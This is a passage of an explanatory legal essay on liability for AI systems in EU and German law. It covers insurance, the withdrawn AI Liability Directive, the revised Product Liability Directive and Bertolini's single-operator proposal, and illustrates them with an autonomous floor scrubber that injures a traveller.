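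### Whether operators could buy the insurance

Motor insurers can set premiums from decades of accident records, but the European Parliament acknowledged that insurers had no comparable claims data for AI systems. Voss was confident that the market would develop suitable policies. Parliament feared that the market, if left alone, would offer uniform policies at excessive premiums. It asked the Commission to work with insurers on better data and new kinds of cover, and suggested looking into insurance attached to the product instead of the responsible person. The lower caps may also have been meant to make AI systems easier to insure, since the expert group had observed that caps help make strict liability insurable.

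The proposal would not have obliged insurers to accept operators. Germany can require every keeper to insure partly because licensed motor insurers must take almost all applicants. A start-up with a new kind of cleaning robot might have found no insurer, and so been unable to operate the robot lawfully. The expert group had recommended compulsory insurance for frequent or severe risks, especially where operators were unlikely to be able to pay victims themselves. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment from 2021, faults the group for its limited treatment of compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

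The EU's motor insurance rules also do more than require a policy. A single premium covers the whole EU, people injured abroad can claim through the insurer's representative in their home country, and every member state must have a body that compensates the victims of uninsured vehicles. The draft regulation has no equivalent. Parliament rejected an EU compensation scheme funded by taxpayers and only encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as mass accidents with losses far above the caps.

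Operators of driverless vans could have relied on the motor insurance system, because the draft regulation accepts existing compulsory insurance if the cover is high enough. The lack of a guarantee fund in the regulation would have mattered more for other machines. If an uninsured delivery drone had injured a French tourist in Munich, the regulation would have given her a claim against the operator, but no fund would have compensated her if the operator could not pay.

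## The AI Liability Directive and its return to fault

The European Commission answered Parliament's request on 28 September 2022 by proposing the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which kept liability based on fault but was meant to make fault easier to prove. It proposed a revision of the Product Liability Directive the same day. The revision became law in 2024, but the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

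### Evidence and presumptions

The Commission worried that the complexity and opacity of AI systems could make carelessness and causation so expensive to prove that victims would not claim. Its directive left the definition of fault to national law and changed only the rules of proof.

The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, as the AI Act defines them. According to the European Parliament's summary, the order could go to the system's provider, to anyone with a provider's obligations or to the user, meaning the person or firm that deploys the system. The victim would have had to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court could demand only necessary and proportionate evidence and would have had to protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the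 evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption (EU Law Analysis, 2023).

A separate presumption concerned causation. A court would presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, on three conditions:

1. The victim proves that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, or the court presumes the breach because the defendant withheld evidence.
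2. It is reasonably likely that the breach influenced the output.
3. The victim proves that the output led to the harm.

The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) mentions a delivery drone whose operator ignores the instructions for use. Suppose the instructions forbid flying in strong wind, the operator flies anyway, and the drone swerves into a pedestrian. The pedestrian has to prove that the operator broke the wind limit and that the swerve injured him. He does not have to prove how the wind affected the drone's software. The operator can still escape liability by proving another cause, for example that the same software error made other drones swerve in calm air.

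For high-risk systems, the presumption of causation would not apply if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. For other systems, it would apply only if the court found causation excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

The victim would still have had to prove fault unless the defendant withheld evidence. The Commission deliberately avoided reversing that burden, so its directive was weaker than even the lower tier of Parliament's text, which did reverse it.

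### Why the Commission put off strict liability

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) compares three options. The first only eases the burden of proof. The second also introduces strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, possibly with compulsory insurance. The Commission chose the third, which eases the burden of proof immediately and leaves strict liability and insurance to a later review. The directive set that review for five years after member states' deadline for implementing it.

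The Commission called rebuttable presumptions the "least interventionist tool". It feared that even a reversed burden of proof would expose companies to higher liability risks, hamper innovation and slow the adoption of AI. It also had little experience to draw on, since most of the AI systems that would strain existing liability law were not yet on the market and the impact assessment found no court cases in which the expected problems had arisen.

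Lack of experience is a reasonable argument for waiting, but it applies to the presumptions too, since nobody had seen a victim's claim fail for lack of them. It also matters less for strict liability than for fault-based liability, because the court does not have to decide what a careful operator of a new machine would have done.

The public consultation drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported both easier proof and strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate, although smaller firms in particular were more open to easing the burden of proof. The Commission's choice was thus closest to what business would accept. But companies did not want the existing uncertainty to continue. In a 2020 survey, 43 per cent of those planning to adopt AI named liability as an external obstacle,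 a higher share than for any other.

The economic estimates are of little help in judging which option was best, because they compare action with inaction. In a study, the consultancy Deloitte estimated the gain from targeted harmonisation at 5 to 7 per cent of the production value of the relevant cross-border trade. The Commission estimated that its directive would add between 500 million and 1.1 billion euros to the value of the EU's AI market. These gains come mainly from more uniform and predictable law. Harmonised strict liability might also have produced such gains, perhaps larger ones, because it would have replaced the differing national concepts of fault. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor who reviewed the impact assessment for Parliament in 2024, criticised its cost-benefit analysis of strict liability as abridged.

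### A cleaning machine in a station hall

Suppose a contractor runs an autonomous floor scrubber in a station hall at 5 kilometres per hour. A traveller kneels to close her suitcase, the machine fails to recognise her, and the collision breaks her hip. She loses 30,000 euros in medical costs and earnings, and a German court would award her another 10,000 for pain and suffering. She has no contract with the contractor.

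German keeper liability does not help her, because section 8 of the Road Traffic Act exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour. The exemption does not cover slow vehicles with an autonomous driving function, but section 1d, in the consolidated text from juris, ties that function to an approved area of public road. A station hall is not public road of this kind, and a floor scrubber probably lacks the required equipment, such as a link to a technical supervisor. The same machine could fall under keeper liability if it were approved to clean a street.

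Evidence is also harder for her to obtain than for the victim of a driverless car. Section 1g lets people demand stored data from the car's keeper if they need it to pursue a claim after an accident. The Act does not require the contractor to provide such data. The contractor probably doesn't have to carry motor insurance either, since slow self-propelled work machines that need no registration are exempt.

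The German legislature has just reconsidered the exemption for slow vehicles. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (Bundesregierung, 2026), extends keeper liability to e-scooters. Victims often cannot identify the rider or prove fault, especially when they trip over a badly parked rental scooter. The number of insured scooters rose from 180,000 in 2020 to 990,000 in 2023, while third-party claims rose from 1,150 to 5,000. Claims per thousand scooters fell from about 6.4 to 5.1, so total harm grew because there were more scooters. This fits the government's argument that rental companies profit from their fleets and should weigh the cost of accidents before enlarging them. Parliament passed the bill unchanged on 9 July 2026 (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im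 Straßenverkehr*, 2026).

The government left slow work vehicles exempt, partly because insuring them would create bureaucratic costs. It also saw no increase in accidents with farm tractors, counting 2,493 involved in 2016 and 2,317 in 2024. Tractors are a poor guide to autonomous scrubbers, but nobody seems to have better figures. The traveller must therefore claim under section 823 of the Civil Code and prove that the contractor was careless.

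She would have had the easiest claim under Parliament's text, if the Commission had put cleaning machines back on the list. She would have had to prove only that the machine's operation caused her injury and what the injury cost her. But she would have recovered only the 30,000 euros, because the text did not cover pain as such.

Under the AI Liability Directive she could have recovered all 40,000, because German law would have determined the damages. But she would have had to identify something the contractor did wrong, such as failing to clean the sensors as often as the instructions required. If the machine counted as high-risk, a court could have ordered the contractor to hand over its maintenance records. Not every floor scrubber would meet the definition of high-risk, which depends partly on EU product safety law. Without a disclosure order, she might never have learned that the sensors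 were dirty.

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, she can claim against the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. She must prove her damage, a defect in the machine and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Once she makes her claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence, whether or not the machine is high-risk. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if she shows that the machine did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such an injury, or if the machine obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

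Who pays depends on why the machine failed to recognise her:

| Cause of the accident | Parliament's text, if the machine is listed | AI Liability Directive | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor did not clean the sensors | Contractor pays | Contractor pays if she proves the omission or the court presumes it | Manufacturer pays only if the machine was also defective, for instance because it should have stopped when its sensors were dirty |
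| A faulty update from the manufacturer | Contractor pays and can seek recourse | Contractor probably owes nothing; manufacturer pays if she proves it was careless | Manufacturer pays if she proves a defect or the court presumes one |
| No carelessness and no defect | Contractor pays | Nobody pays | Nobody pays |

The last row matters because a machine can be as safe as anyone may reasonably expect and still occasionally hit someone.

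### The withdrawal

Negotiations on the AI Liability Directive waited for the AI Act, whose definitions the directive used. Once the final Act was available, European Commission staff prepared an updated draft, *AI Liability Directive* (2024). On 11 February 2025 the Commission nevertheless listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It promised to assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

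Voss, by then in charge of the directive in Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, called the decision a strategic mistake that would benefit large technology companies. Consumer and civil society groups urged the Commission to start work on new rules. But Kosma Złotowski, who was preparing the opinion of Parliament's consumer protection committee, had already called the directive premature and unnecessary. Opponents argued that companies should first get used to the AI Act and the revised product rules.

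Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, defended the withdrawal by saying that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, since each country would have implemented it differently. In 2022 the Commission had called a directive the most suitable instrument because it would provide the desired harmonisation. Virkkunen's criticism was fair, because a common presumption about causation achieves limited uniformity if 27 legal systems keep their own definitions of fault. But her criticism is equally an argument for a regulation, which Parliament had asked for.

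### Bertolini's single operator

Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, argued for returning to strict liability in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, his July 2025 study for Parliament. He considers a fault rule with an eased burden of proof a poor substitute, because victims still have to litigate over technical details and national laws continue to differ. If the EU does nothing, he expects member states to fill the gap with their own rules. He proposes strict liability for high-risk AI systems, placed on a single operator who controls the system and benefits economically from it. That operator would compensate the victim, insure the risk and recover the cost from others in the supply chain who were responsible.

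The cost of proof is a strong point in his favour. Suppose the traveller needs an expert report for 15,000 euros and has a one-in-three chance of proving a defect. If she wins, she receives her 40,000 euros and the manufacturer reimburses the report. If she loses, she has to pay for it herself. On average she can expect

1/3 × 40,000 − 2/3 × 15,000 ≈ 3,300 euros,

and this does not yet include the other side's legal costs, which she would also owe if she lost. She may sensibly decide not to sue, even though the law gives her a claim. Presumptions improve her odds, but strict liability makes the report unnecessary for her and leaves any dispute about the defect to the contractor's insurer.

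Naming one operator also avoids a difficulty in Parliament's text, which made several operators liable together and left them to argue about their shares. The contractor is the obvious operator to name if it owns the scrubber and decides when to run it. But if the manufacturer rents out the machine, monitors it remotely and charges by the square metre, both firms control and profit from it. A rule that names the operator in advance would have to specify which firm that is under such contracts, or the traveller would face a new dispute about whom to sue.

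Wagner's objection that liability should follow the manufacturer's control applies here too. Bertolini can reply that his operator has recourse, but a small cleaning contractor would face the same problems of proof as a motor insurer and may have less bargaining power than its supplier. The Commission's concern about innovation also has some force. A contractor that cannot find affordable insurance may keep using human cleaners even if the machine would cause fewer injuries. Strict liability for the machine alone would encourage this, because the contractor would pay for every accident the machine causes but only for those its staff cause through carelessness.

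Another reply is that the revised product liability rules already cover many of these accidents. They help victims of software errors, who can now obtain evidence and rely on presumptions. They do not help when a machine with no defect causes harm, or when the operator's conduct is the cause and the operator has the records. Strict liability would add little cost if those accidents are rare, and if they are common, leaving the victims uncompensated is hard to defend. Compulsory insurance would add costs even if the accidents were rare, because every operator would have to arrange it.

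Bertolini's choice of which systems to cover is harder to defend than his choice of who should pay. The AI Act's high-risk category includes software for sorting job applications, which causes no physical injury, but may exclude a simple floor scrubber. The traveller could therefore lose her claim again because the machine in her accident was not classed as high-risk.

### The law in December 2026

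The revised Product Liability Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. Germany is transposing it with a new Product Liability Act, based on the federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gives 8 October as the date of the Bundestag's vote, and the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that week that the Bundestag had passed the law.

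Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that from 9 December the German rules cover apps, other software and AI systems, and that consumers can also claim for lost data. *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the medical technology association BVMed, lists the manufacturer's duty to disclose evidence and the new presumptions, and notes that the reform abandons liability caps. German manufacturers will thus face unlimited product liability, while the Road Traffic Act still limits the liability of a driverless car's keeper for injuries to 10 million euros.

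The new rules apply only to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, according to *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026) by the accounting firm PwC Deutschland. If the contractor's scrubber went on the market in 2025 and hits the traveller in 2027, she generally has to rely on the old law, without the new disclosure duty and presumptions. Companies use such machines for years, so the old law will govern many accidents for some time.

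The Commission does not appear to have proposed a new liability rule for AI operators since it withdrew the proposed directive. The traveller still has only the section 823 claim against the contractor, regardless of when the machine was sold.
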